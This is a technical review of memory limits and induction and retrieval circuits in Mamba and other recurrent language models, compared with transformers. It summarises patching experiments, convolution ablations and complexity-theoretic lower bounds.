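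Some failures have even less to do with memory. In *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models five orderings of three numbers, followed by one of those orderings in reverse, and asked for the position of the original. The relevant information is less than 30 bits, yet Mamba struggled with the task, while transformers learned it easily. The short convolution that can supply Mamba's one-token shift for induction makes this kind of matching harder. It gives each of the last few tokens a different weight, so a sequence and its reverse leave different blends in the state. Performance improved considerably when Chen and colleagues let the state-space layer also read the unblended tokens, with position encoding added.

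### When the answer is a single token

Most uses of context require one fact from a text rather than all of it. In associative recall, a model reads a list of keys and their values, then has to give the value of one key. Counting possible outputs gives only a weak lower bound on the size of the state here, because the answer is so short. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, instead treated the state as a message from someone who has read the list to someone who knows only the question.

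Suppose two lists give different values for "Marta" but leave the model in the same state. The model then gives the same answer about "Marta" for both lists, so it is wrong about at least one. To answer every possible question correctly, it needs a different state for every possible list, so the state's size in bits must grow in proportion to the list's length. Writing out intermediate reasoning (chain of thought) doesn't help, because the model generates that reasoning from the same state and can't recover information the state has lost.

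Wen and colleagues proved a similar limit for deciding whether a list of connections forms a tree, meaning a connected network without loops. A late connection may close a loop with any of the earlier ones, so the model has to remember them. Transformers can solve this problem with chain of thought.

In small experiments on networks of 16, 32 and 64 nodes, Mamba's accuracy with chain of thought fell quickly as the networks grew. Wen and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory. But listing the connections of a 64-node tree takes at most 756 bits, which fit in 48 16-bit numbers, so a shortage of bits probably wasn't the cause here either.

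In theory, the limit goes away if the model can call a tool to search the text or has a single softmax attention layer at the end. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent model with either addition and chain of thought can represent a solution to any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof does not show that training would find such a solution. In the tree experiments, all models became almost perfect once they could search.

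*Zoology* (2023) introduced a harder test, multi-query associative recall, in which a model must recall the values of several keys from the same text, so it can't do well by keeping only one or two pairs. According to a review by Wen and colleagues, research in 2023 found that models whose gates ignore the input recalled less than transformers, and that making the gates depend on the input, as Mamba does, improved recall.

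### Enlarging the state

Ren, Li and Liu (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning*, found that Mamba can copy accurately if its size grows linearly with the length of the input, but it then saves nothing over a transformer. They did find savings on reasoning problems in which each step depends only on nearby steps.

A more modest option is to give the model a larger fixed-size state. Shen and colleagues did this by changing four layers in each of two trained 1.3-billion-parameter models, one using gated linear attention (GLA) and the other Mamba-2. In GLA, the state of H heads with keys of size dₖ and values of size dᵥ holds H·dₖ·dᵥ numbers. Merging the heads into one makes the state H times as large without adding parameters, because every key component now pairs with every value component. Mamba-2's heads already share one key, so the researchers lengthened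 that key instead.

They then trained the models on another 10 billion tokens and compared them with models given ordinary further training. The recall scores are averages for finding an item planted in texts of up to 64,000 tokens:

| Model | Original state | Larger state | Recall, original | Recall, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA | 12.6 million numbers | 18.9 million | 26.0% | 42.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 25.0 million numbers | 37.4 million | 33.2% | 39.2% |

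Both states grew by about 50%, but GLA's recall improved much more and ended up better than Mamba-2's, even though GLA's state was half the size. Total size is a poor guide to recall here because a planted item takes up very few bits, and both models already had plenty. Longer keys may have helped by reducing interference between records. Other changes may also have contributed. Shen and colleagues reset some of the weights when they enlarged the states, and they found that GLA works better with one head than with several. On more general recall tasks, the relative gains were only 3.36% for GLA and 1.1% for Mamba-2.

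The computation needed to update and read the state for each token grows in proportion to the state's size, which is one reason to enlarge the state in only a few layers.

### Limits that depended on unproved conjectures

The lower bounds on memory from Jelassi and colleagues and from Wen and colleagues need no unproved assumption, but the limits on computing time in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) depend on a conjecture about a logic problem. Alman and Yu studied the task of finding the most or least similar pair among n documents, each represented by the key words it contains. Comparing every pair takes time proportional to n². They proved that, if the conjecture holds, no algorithm can do the task in "truly subquadratic" time, meaning n^(2−ε) for some fixed ε above zero.

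The logic problem, k-SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on k variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The strong version (SETH) was that, as k grows, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves k-SAT in less than exponential time for every fixed k. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this refutes both hypotheses, since SETH implies ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation.

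Alman and Yu's lower bounds also follow from the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture (OVC). The problem is to decide whether, among n lists of zeros and ones of length c·log n, there are two that never have a 1 in the same position. For any fixed c, known algorithms are slightly faster than quadratic, but their advantage vanishes as c grows. OVC is the conjecture that every algorithm has this limitation. SETH implies OVC, but nobody has shown that OVC implies SETH, so OVC could be true even if SETH is false.

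| Result in Alman and Yu | Assumption | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No truly subquadratic algorithm finds the least similar pair, even approximately | SETH or OVC | Holds if OVC is true |
| None finds the exact most similar pair | SETH or OVC | Holds if OVC is true |
| None finds an approximately most similar pair | SETH in the theorem, but the paper treats OVC as interchangeable | Holds if OVC is true |
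| One attention unit can detect an orthogonal pair, or a pair above or below a similarity threshold | None | Holds |

The positive result in the last row depends on the sharpness of softmax. For orthogonal pairs, Alman and Yu set the attention score between two documents to −3 log n times the number of key words they share. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a document that shares no key words gets n³ times the weight of one that shares a single word. They also add an empty document with value zero, which receives almost all the weight when no orthogonal partner exists. The output is then at least 1/(n + 1) for a document with an orthogonal partner, and much smaller if there are no orthogonal pairs.

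As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make their consequences false. But OVC has lost an important argument in its favour, and the remaining evidence is mostly that many people have looked for a faster algorithm and failed. That kind of evidence has become less convincing. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Gasarch, 2026) describes two similar conjectures that were refuted in the same month, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and the other about shortest paths in a network. The new algorithms lower the exponents only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, but each improvement is enough to refute its conjecture.

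For a model that reads the documents once with a fixed-size state, the limit can be proved without a conjecture. Suppose each document contains one word from each of 30 pairs, plus one word common to all of them. About a billion such documents are possible. Now suppose a text lists half of them and ends with a document made of the opposite words from one possible document. This last document shares no words with that one, but shares at least one word with every other possible document. To tell whether the list contained the one with no shared words, the model's state must record which documents appeared, which takes about a billion bits. The Mamba-2 model's 400 million bits would not be enough, although the text would have to be impractically long to reach this limit.

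The refutation does not change how fast any language model runs in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Alman and Yu's lower bounds also apply only to sufficiently large inputs, so even before October 2026 they did not predict how well a particular model would compare a few dozen documents.

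## Induction in small models trained on associative recall

Copying scores measure how much a model retains, but not how it finds the right token. To study this, Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models on associative recall and patched their activations (*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, 2025). Their 2025 version concluded that Mamba solves the task without induction, but they reversed this conclusion in the January 2026 revision after looking inside Mamba's layers.

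### The task and the intervention

Each document lists 32 pairs of a key and a value, then a divider and one of the keys, and the model must give that key's value. A shorter document might read K 7 R 2 M 9, then the divider, then R, and the answer would be 2. The tokens come from a vocabulary of 8,192, and each document uses new pairings, so memorising pairs doesn't help. A model that guessed among the listed values would be right about 3% of the time.

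The group trained two-layer models from scratch on about 100,000 documents, counting only the error on the final answer. They tried several widths up to 256 and a range of learning rates for each of seven architectures: softmax attention, Based, Mamba, DeltaNet and three older designs built on convolutions or earlier SSM layers (H3, Hyena and BaseConv).

To trace the answer, the researchers first corrupt the relevant key. In the example, they would change the first R to T. The list then no longer shows which value belongs to R, and the model's probability for 2 collapses. They run the corrupted document again, but overwrite the activation at one position, between the first and second layers, with its counterpart from the intact document. If the probability recovers, that position held the missing information by the end of the first layer. Which position works indicates how far the first layer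 had got:

| Position that restores the answer | State of the work after the first layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Value (2) | The key's identity has reached the value, and the second layer still has to look it up | Induction across two layers |
| Query (the final R) | The answer has already reached the query | Retrieval within the first layer |
| Key (the first R) | The key's identity has not moved | Retrieval within the second layer |

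The group scores each patch by the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

score = (restored − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

If corrupting the key lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.05 and the patch raises it to 0.80, the score is 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88.

### What the patches between layers showed

The transformer answered 100% of the questions correctly, Based 98.9% and Mamba 90.3%. In the transformer and Based, restoring the value position recovered the answer, as expected if they use the standard induction circuit. Without position information, the transformer's accuracy at the largest width fell to 5.6%, presumably because a previous-token head needs that information to locate the previous token.

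Based's result follows partly from its design. In these experiments, its first layer was a convolution over three tokens, and only the second used linear attention. The first layer could not connect a distant query to the list, so it could do little except combine neighbouring tokens. Still, the second layer shows that linear attention can perform the retrieval step almost perfectly at this scale, with a convolution in place of the previous-token head.

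In Mamba and DeltaNet, restoring the query position recovered the answer, but restoring the value position had little effect. The 2025 version found the same for the best H3 and Hyena models. It called this mechanism direct retrieval and distinguished it from induction because direct retrieval stored no association at the value.

Single-layer experiments supported part of that account. Arora, Rathi and colleagues found that one-layer attention and one-layer Based failed at associative recall, as expected if the mechanism needs two layers. In the 2025 runs, however, a one-layer Mamba scored 96.3%, compared with 91.3% for the two-layer version. The difference is 16 of the 320 test documents, too few to show that a second layer does harm, but one layer was clearly enough for Mamba.

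### Binding inside Mamba's layer

Patching between layers cannot distinguish two ways Mamba might retrieve the answer. The first layer might store R and 2 separately and connect them only when the query arrives, or it might bind them early and look up the pair later. Either way, the answer would be at the query position by the end of the first layer, so patching would give the same result.

The short convolution is the most likely place for early binding. The group narrowed Mamba's filter from its usual four tokens to three, two and one, and also removed it. Mamba failed to learn the task without the filter or with a width of one, which gives no access to neighbouring tokens, and accuracy rose sharply at a width of two. Based also did much worse when a long convolution replaced its short one. Hyena has a short convolution too but scored only about 30%, so a short convolution is not enough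 by itself.

For the revision, Arora, Rathi and colleagues also intervened inside the layer. They found that the convolution binds key and value at the next key, which is M in the example. At that position, a filter four tokens wide covers M, 2, R and 7. Each channel has its own filter weights, so some channels can pass on mainly the token two places back and others mainly the token one place back. In the simplest case, the layer then writes this record to its state:

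at M: key = R, value = 2

When R appears again as the query, the state-space update reads out 2. The group therefore concluded that Mamba does perform induction, using a convolution for the association step and its recurrent state for retrieval. The results from patching between layers were correct, but the group had drawn too strong a conclusion from them in the 2025 version.

Mamba must be able to bind a pair somewhere other than at the next key, because it could learn the task with a filter two tokens wide, which covers both R and 2 only when it is at 2. The 2025 version also found that wider filters moved retrieval towards the first layer. Where a Mamba model binds a pair, and in which layer it retrieves it, may therefore depend on the filter width. DeltaNet's patching results between layers are ambiguous in the same way as Mamba's, so they are not evidence that DeltaNet skips the association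 step.

### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, the value always comes immediately after its key, so the task suits a short filter. Language is less regular. For example, four words separate the name from its verb in "Marta, who had just arrived, waved". Arora, Rathi and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance varies.

Its documents come from a randomly generated grammar. Each rule replaces a placeholder with a series of symbols, the last of which is a token that counts as the parent of the others. After the document and a divider, the model receives one token and must name its parent. Other phrases can come between a token and its parent, so the model cannot find the answer by always looking a fixed number of positions from the token. If the token occurs more than once, the model must name the parent of its last occurrence.

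In the 2025 runs with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and rules of up to ten symbols, Mamba did surprisingly well, reaching 92.2% against the transformer's 80.9%. The patching results resembled those from associative recall. Restoring the value position helped in attention and Based, while Mamba's retrieval took place within a single layer. With a vocabulary of 8,192, Mamba's retrieval tended to move from the first layer to the second.

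The revision adds that Mamba without convolutions learns induction on Treecall across two layers, with the record at the value position, as in a transformer. The first layer's recurrent state must then perform the association step, over distances that vary between pairs. So the state-space update can bind tokens without a convolution, although Mamba seems to use the convolution when it has one. Removing the convolutions prevented Mamba from learning ordinary recall in the group's experiments. One possible reason is that a vague preference for recent tokens, which decay provides, helps on Treecall, whereas ordinary recall requires a shift of exactly one token among thousands of possible keys.

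Treecall is a weaker test of induction than its design suggests. A one-layer transformer, which fails at ordinary recall, scored 74.7% on the version with 20 tokens and short rules, so many of the questions must have an easier solution. Some of this accuracy probably comes from learning which parents are more likely under the grammar. With a fifth of the possible question-and-answer pairs held out of training, the transformer scored 95.6% on familiar pairs and 68.1% on new ones. Mamba also answered some of the new pairs correctly, so it had not merely memorised the grammar, but it generalised less well than the transformer.

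### Does binding at the next key count as induction?

Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head as one that attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token. Mamba would not meet this definition because it stores the pair one position later, so a plot of its mixing matrix should show the weight at M rather than at 2. But the definition describes one implementation in one architecture, and it would exclude any model that stored the right pair at a slightly different position.

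Defining induction by its two steps, association and retrieval, avoids this problem but can be too permissive. Wen and colleagues' argument implies that a recurrent state that can answer every possible question must already determine which value goes with which key. If that alone counted as association, every recurrent model that mastered the task would count as performing induction, and the term would no longer distinguish between mechanisms.

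A more useful requirement is that the model stores the value in a record that the key can retrieve. The record Mamba forms at the next key meets this requirement. The pointer arithmetic that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2 does not, because it looks up a position and never stores the pair. By this standard, Mamba and the transformer use the same algorithm but implement it with different components.

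The difference in components still matters for anyone who studies or edits these models. A transformer's previous-token head writes its record to the residual stream, where every later layer can read it. Mamba stores the record in one layer's recurrent state, which no other layer can read directly. A later layer can use the fact that 2 follows R only if the first layer reads it out or the later layer forms the association again. An experimenter who patches only the residual stream will miss the record, as happened in the 2025 version.

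### Recall without the convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) obtained a result that conflicts with the convolution ablations. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, they trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on a version of the task with several questions per document. A one-layer Mamba scored 99% with its convolution and 98% without it. They concluded that Mamba's ability comes from the state-space update rather than the convolution.

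Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50 passes through the data, compared with 16 for Arora, Rathi and colleagues, used models as wide as 2,048, and gave them several answers to learn from in each document. The most important difference is that they searched learning rates on a finer grid. Mamba's accuracy was close to zero at most learning rates and close to perfect within a narrow range, which a coarse search can miss. Transformers learned the task over a much wider range. If a model fails after its convolution is removed, it could therefore be unable to represent a solution, or it could just be harder to train.

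It is not obvious how a one-layer model without a filter would solve the task. In plain linear attention, the key at 2 depends only on 2, so a query for R cannot find it. Mamba has one other route because its decay depends on the current token. The value 2 can rescale whatever R left in the state, but so can every later token. Okpekpe and Orvieto compared training curves and final scores but did not trace this computation, so their result shows that a solution exists, but not whether it involves induction.

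*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) used matched training to try to settle the disagreement. It measured sensitivity to learning rates and still found that the convolution contributed substantially in more than one family of models. Most likely, a short convolution makes the association step much easier to learn, even if a carefully tuned model can do without one.

Adding a convolution to softmax attention gives clearer evidence of what the convolution can do. Okpekpe and Orvieto started from a one-layer transformer that scored 2%. Adding a convolution to the keys alone raised this to 99%, as expected, because the key at 2 then also contains R. Adding one to the queries alone left the score at 2%, since it can only mix in the tokens just before the question. Adding one to the values alone also gave 99%. The simple explanation does not account for this result,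 because the value at R can take in only earlier tokens, and 2 comes later.

Their tuning also changes how to read the copying results of Jelassi and colleagues. On the same copying task, a Mamba model with 150 million parameters scored 16% with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, but 100% with 12 layers and a width of 1,408. Some of the gap between Mamba and transformers in that work could reflect the models' shape and learning rate, though the proven limit on memory still holds.

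### Short convolutions in larger models

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, turned the short filter into a general component called a Canon layer, which applies the filter to a token's vector and adds the result to that vector. The layer can go before or inside the attention or recurrent part, and before or inside the feed-forward part. Allen-Zhu's argument for it starts from induction, where a transformer has to use a whole attention layer to move information one place to the right. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128, but a width of 16 was enough with either a second layer or Canon layers.

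On Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks, removing Mamba-2's built-in convolution reduced its performance to that of GLA, a much simpler design. Allen-Zhu considers associative recall too shallow for comparing architectures because small models solve it easily, and instead uses tasks that require several lookups in a row. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that a Canon layer in the first block alone brought only a small part of the gain on these tasks, while later layers brought most of it. Binding adjacent tokens is therefore only part of what these filters contribute.

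Part 4.2 tests the idea in language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. All the linear models kept their built-in filters, and half also had Canon layers added in three other places. Without the added Canon layers, an improved Gated DeltaNet beat an improved GLA by up to 1.1 points in average score on 13 standard benchmarks. With them, the two scored within 0.3 points of each other. Allen-Zhu suggests that the delta rule may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens.

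The benchmarks don't fully support that inference, since they mostly test knowledge stored in the weights. Yang and colleagues found that models with a delta rule were better than Mamba-2 at retaining a long identifier, a task closer to the rule's purpose. On Allen-Zhu's own retrieval test, however, the delta rule gave no consistent advantage. In this test, the model reads five people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text, and must then give the first person's year. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and Canon layers in both models, GLA scored 71.4% and Gated DeltaNet 54.9% at 3 billion parameters, but at 8 billion they scored 66.6% and 68.2%.

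Both results are poor for such a simple question. Without the unrelated text, every model scored at least 99.1%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models ranged from about 72% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter transformers stayed above 97%. Each recurrent layer of the 8-billion-parameter models stores about a million numbers, so five names and years should fit easily. The linear models have the filters that make association easy, and they can look up a year in a short text. They have more trouble keeping the names and years intact, or retrieving them, after processing other text, and Allen-Zhu's accuracy scores don't distinguish between these two failures.

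Small recall experiments avoid most of this difficulty because their models have one to three layers, learn a single task and often receive a training signal only for the answer. Pretrained Mamba models may bind pairs differently. Bick, Xing and Gu describe a retrieval circuit in such models that spans two layers.

A modest change to a synthetic task can alter the ranking of architectures. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) replaced tokens with random vectors, so that the query is only correlated with the vector it should match. Transformers formed previous-token and induction heads, and their error dropped sharply as these heads formed. H3 and Hyena, both designed to do well at associative recall, stayed at a much higher error even with 30 times as many training steps. The older SSM S4 and a conventional recurrent network also failed. Gonon and colleagues did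 not test Mamba.

Whether a model learns recall also depends on its training objective. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares GLA, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention with softmax attention in otherwise similar language models, and finds the linear ones particularly weak at retrieval by matching a preceding sequence. Linear-attention models learned to do a substantial amount of recall when trained on it directly, but ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce the same ability. A small model that learns induction from thousands of recall questions therefore shows what its architecture can learn, which may be more than a language model with the same layers learns from ordinary text.

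## Induction and name-tracking circuits in pretrained Mamba models

Mamba learns induction from ordinary text. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit in Mamba-130M, a 24-layer language model. They found the same two steps as in a transformer, association and retrieval, but in Mamba both happen in one layer.

### The induction circuit in Mamba-130M

The group used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a corrupted activation affect the output only along chosen routes by keeping every activation off those routes at its intact value. The intact prompts had the form [A][B] ... [A], with the two As 8 to 128 tokens apart. The group averaged each test over 128 random examples.

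To find the layer that holds the answer, Wang and colleagues first changed B to another token and patched each layer's recurrent state just before the second A. Patching layer 17 (counting from 0) lowered B's logit by 8 to 10 points at every distance. A drop of 8 points cuts B's odds against any token with an unchanged logit by a factor of about 3,000. Patching layer 20 lowered B's logit by 0.7 to 2 points, and patching most other layers had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues don't discuss layer 12, but patching it lowered the logit by about 2 points at the two longest distances, more than patching layer 20 did there.

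To find where the information enters layer 17's state, they next patched the input to the state-space update one token at a time. Patching the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while patching A, B or either of the two later positions they tested changed it by about half a point at most. In "Marta Quill waved. Marta", the layer would therefore record "Quill" at "waved".

The last test examined the input of the short convolution. The position that mattered was that of whichever token was corrupted, B or the first A. When the first A was corrupted, the score of B fell by 8 to 11 points. So the convolution at the token after B combines the two preceding tokens, A and B. The drop is also evidence that the layer uses A to retrieve B, rather than merely favouring recent tokens. B was still in the text, but the layer had stored it with the wrong key and could no longer retrieve it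 at the second A.

| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A previous-token head copies A to B's position | Layer 17's convolution merges A and B at the token after B |
| Storage | The residual stream at B, which all later layers can read | Layer 17's recurrent state |
| Retrieval | An induction head in a later layer matches the second A with its key at B | The second A reads the state in the same layer |
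| Output | The head's output-value circuit raises B's logit | The layer's output, multiplied by a gate, raises B's logit |

Layers other than 17 may still contribute. The first test kept the patched state from affecting the output through any other layer's state, so a layer that only supplied information to layer 17's state would have appeared irrelevant.

### The off-by-one pattern

Wang and colleagues call the one-token delay "off-by-one" and leave its cause unexplained. The delay is not obviously necessary, since the filter already covers both A and B when the layer processes B.

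The small Mamba models of Arora, Rathi and colleagues showed the same delay on associative recall, where the next key is unrelated to the pair before it and so adds no useful information. This suggests that Mamba does not delay storing B in order to use the text that follows.

A more likely but untested explanation is that Mamba derives its key, query and value from the same filtered vector. With the delay, the layer can use separate channels to take the query from the current token, the value from the previous token and the key from the token before that. Without the delay, the query and the value would both have to come from the current token. Gated DeltaNet filters its queries, keys and values separately, so it should benefit less from the delay if this explanation is right.

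*Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) suggests why Mamba relies on a convolution for induction. It proves that an SSM whose state is a single number cannot solve an induction task if its gate depends only on the current input, but can if the gate depends on the state. In experiments with eight-number states, models whose gates depended only on the input also failed consistently. Mamba's gates depend only on the input too, but the convolution has already added the preceding tokens to that input. The proof does not extend to models as large as those of Okpekpe and Orvieto, which learned recall without a convolution.

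### Naming the right person

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a task that induction alone cannot solve. The model reads text such as "Then Anna, Ben and Clara went to the park. Clara and Anna gave a ball to" and should continue with "Ben", the only name that appears just once. Induction would predict "the", which followed the earlier "to". According to a summary of earlier work in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), attention heads in GPT-2 small move the candidate names towards the output and suppress the repeated one.

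Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied Mamba-370M, which has 48 layers and answered about 96% of their prompts correctly. When they patched in activations from prompts with a different answer, the inputs to layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Zeroing a single layer's output also hurt performance most at these two layers. To find which layers must move information between tokens, they corrupted the input to the convolution in every layer, then restored layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Every resulting set of restored layers also included layer 15, but 82% of the sets left out layer 0, so layer 0 seems to work mainly on each token separately.

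Like the induction circuit, layer 39 adds a name to its state one token late. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched each slot of the layer's filter separately and found that the name enters through the slot for one token back. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay on this task in Mamba-130M. In Mamba-370M, the slot for three tokens back is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the filter can reach back only two tokens.

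Layer 39 also appears to write the names to its state in a simple linear form. For each name and position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the input to the state-space update at the token after the name, using 50 to 100 examples. In a new prompt, they then subtracted the original name's average from this input and added another name's. This made the model favour the substituted name over the original in more than 95% of cases. Because they edited the input to the state and not the stored state, the result is only indirect evidence about how the state holds the names.

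Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they were much less compatible with averages from the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. The layer therefore receives first and second mentions in different forms. Its own filter is unlikely to create this difference, because the third and fifth names both follow "and". The verbs after them differ, but so do the tokens after the first three names, whose averages are interchangeable. An earlier layer must be marking the repeated names, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not establish how.

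Much of the circuit is still unknown. Nobody has traced how Mamba chooses the name that occurred once, which is the central step of the task. The second mention of a name might cancel the first in the state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of the step size Δ adding and removing information, but learned little from their plots. The role of layer 15 and how later layers decode the answer are also unknown.

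An automated search was of limited help because it identifies connections without explaining what they do. It estimated the importance of every connection between layers and kept the smallest set that gave 85% accuracy. Further pruning produced a circuit that scored 88% on new prompts and again contained the one-token shift. But when the search treated each token position separately, it found that nearly every layer before 39 sent information about every name to layer 39.

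### Serial recall in larger models

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) compared four transformers of 7 to 9 billion parameters with Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B. The prompts repeat one token several times, with random tokens after each occurrence, and end with that token. A model that uses induction should raise the probability of every token that followed an earlier occurrence. All seven models did so, although the probabilities were small. With three repetitions, each of these following tokens got roughly 0.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, 1% in Mamba-130M and more than 10% in RecurrentGemma.

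A second test required more precise matching. The prompt contained five three-token sequences with the same middle token, separated by 200 random tokens, and ended with the first two tokens of one sequence. The transformers and RecurrentGemma usually gave the correct third token the highest probability. Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba were less reliable, especially when the matching sequence was near the end of the prompt.

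For the transformers, Bajaj and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they show the induction pattern and disabled the top 1, 10, 50 or 100. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced recall more than disabling the same number of random heads. The largest effect was in Llama, where disabling 100 heads lowered the average probability by 0.00022, roughly a quarter of its original value. The median difference from disabling random heads was only 0.000035.

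Mamba has no attention heads to rank, so the group scored each channel by multiplying its output by the gradient of the correct token's log-probability. This estimates how much the channel contributes to the right answer. The table gives the fall in recall on the first test after removing the highest-scoring channels or the same number of random ones:

| Model | Top 5% | Random 5% | Top 10% | Random 10% |
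|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 98.4% | 6.2% | 94.2% | 58.3% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 92.6% | 11.0% | 90.4% | 38.5% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 68.2% | 43.2% | 96.9% | 58.9% |

Removing 1% of channels had erratic effects. In Mamba-130M, removing random channels nearly doubled recall, and in Falcon3-Mamba, removing random channels did more harm than removing the top-scoring ones.

These effects are much larger than those in the transformers, but they are weaker evidence of an induction circuit. Bajaj and colleagues chose the heads for a specific attention pattern and the channels for their influence on the answer. Channels that do general processing would also strongly affect the answer. Jiang and Zhang (2026) show in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* how misleading such a result can be. In two Mamba models of nearly 3 billion parameters, they selected units that respond strongly to the marker that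 opens a text. Disabling those units cut the models' success at finding a planted item from 30 out of 30 to zero, although the selection had nothing to do with retrieval.

RecurrentGemma is also an imperfect test of recurrent layers, because it is a hybrid model with softmax attention over a local window, and these prompts fit inside that window. Bajaj and colleagues describe the channels as functionally analogous to induction heads and do not claim a one-to-one match.

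### How far the circuits agree

The behaviour found in transformers also appears in every model tested, though less reliably where Mamba has to tell similar sequences apart. The best evidence that the algorithm is also the same comes from patching in Mamba-130M, which supports both association and retrieval. However, Wang and colleagues made only a qualitative comparison between Mamba's main route and the standard picture of the transformer circuit.

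That account is itself a simplification. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested it on a small transformer by replacing every activation that the account treats as irrelevant. It explained only 35% of the loss attributed to the induction heads, while a version with more routes explained 89%. Nobody seems to have produced such a figure for Mamba, so it is unclear how much of its induction the route through layer 17 accounts for. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) sets out formal conditions for two networks to share an interpretation, which could make the comparison between Mamba and transformers stricter. For the naming task, too little of Mamba's algorithm is known to make that comparison.

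The components clearly differ, since a convolution performs the function of the previous-token head. They may also be hard to identify. In Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang found a second set of heads that shared only 13 of the first set's 254 members. Disabling the second set did at least as much damage as disabling the first. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that no circuit it identified in Mamba was sufficient by itself. Both results concern other behaviours, but they suggest that layer 17 or layer 39 may not be the only route.

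Nobody has tested whether these circuits represent information in the same way in Mamba and in transformers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's name vectors come from one model, and nobody has mapped them onto a transformer's. Wang and colleagues found many similar features in Mamba and a transformer but did not connect those features to the steps of the induction circuit.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the induction circuit in a pretrained Mamba-2, RWKV or Gated DeltaNet model. Wang and colleagues extended their feature comparison, but not their circuit analysis, to RWKV and to models of 2.8 billion parameters. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) traces information through Mamba and Mamba-2, but for facts stored in the weights. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports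 perfect accuracy on synthetic recall tasks but does not examine the mechanism. The detailed circuit evidence therefore comes from two first-generation Mamba models with fewer than 400 million parameters.

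## Retrieval heads in transformer and state-space language models

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for retrieval circuits in much larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They concluded that transformers and SSMs use the same two-stage mechanism and that a few heads carry it out in both. They attribute the weaker retrieval of SSMs to less precise versions of these heads. "Head" here means a mixing head, which can be an attention head, a Mamba-2 head or a single channel of the original Mamba.

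### Gather and Aggregate heads

One of Bick and colleagues' examples comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The prompt contains a question about the central node of 802.11 wireless operations, lists four options on separate lines (A. WPA, B. Access Point, C. WAP, D. Access Port), and ends with "Answer:". The model must reply with a letter, so it has to identify the correct answer and find the matching letter in the prompt.

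In Llama-3.1-8B, a Gather head (head 22 in layer 16, counting from 0) acts at the newline that ends each option. It attends to the option's tokens and adds a condensed version of them to the residual stream, so the newline after "Access Point" encodes both the option and its letter. An Aggregate head (head 24 in layer 17) acts at the end of the prompt. It attends to the four newlines, most strongly to the second, and copies from that one the information the model uses to answer "B".

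The same heads help with dictionary lookup. The prompt lists pairs such as "present:50", "institute:0" and "scallops:84" on separate lines, then asks for the value of "scallops". According to *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), the Gather head moves each pair's key and value into the newline that follows them. The Aggregate head finds the newline that matches "scallops" and extracts the value, 84.

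These two stages resemble the association and retrieval steps of induction, but a Gather head condenses a segment of any length, while a previous-token head moves information by exactly one position. Mamba's short convolution spans only four tokens, which can be too few to cover a segment. If a tokenizer splits the first option into "A", ".", "W", "PA" and a newline, the filter at the newline reaches back only to the full stop and misses the letter. To connect the letter to the rest of the option, a Mamba model needs its recurrent state or the filters of several successive layers.

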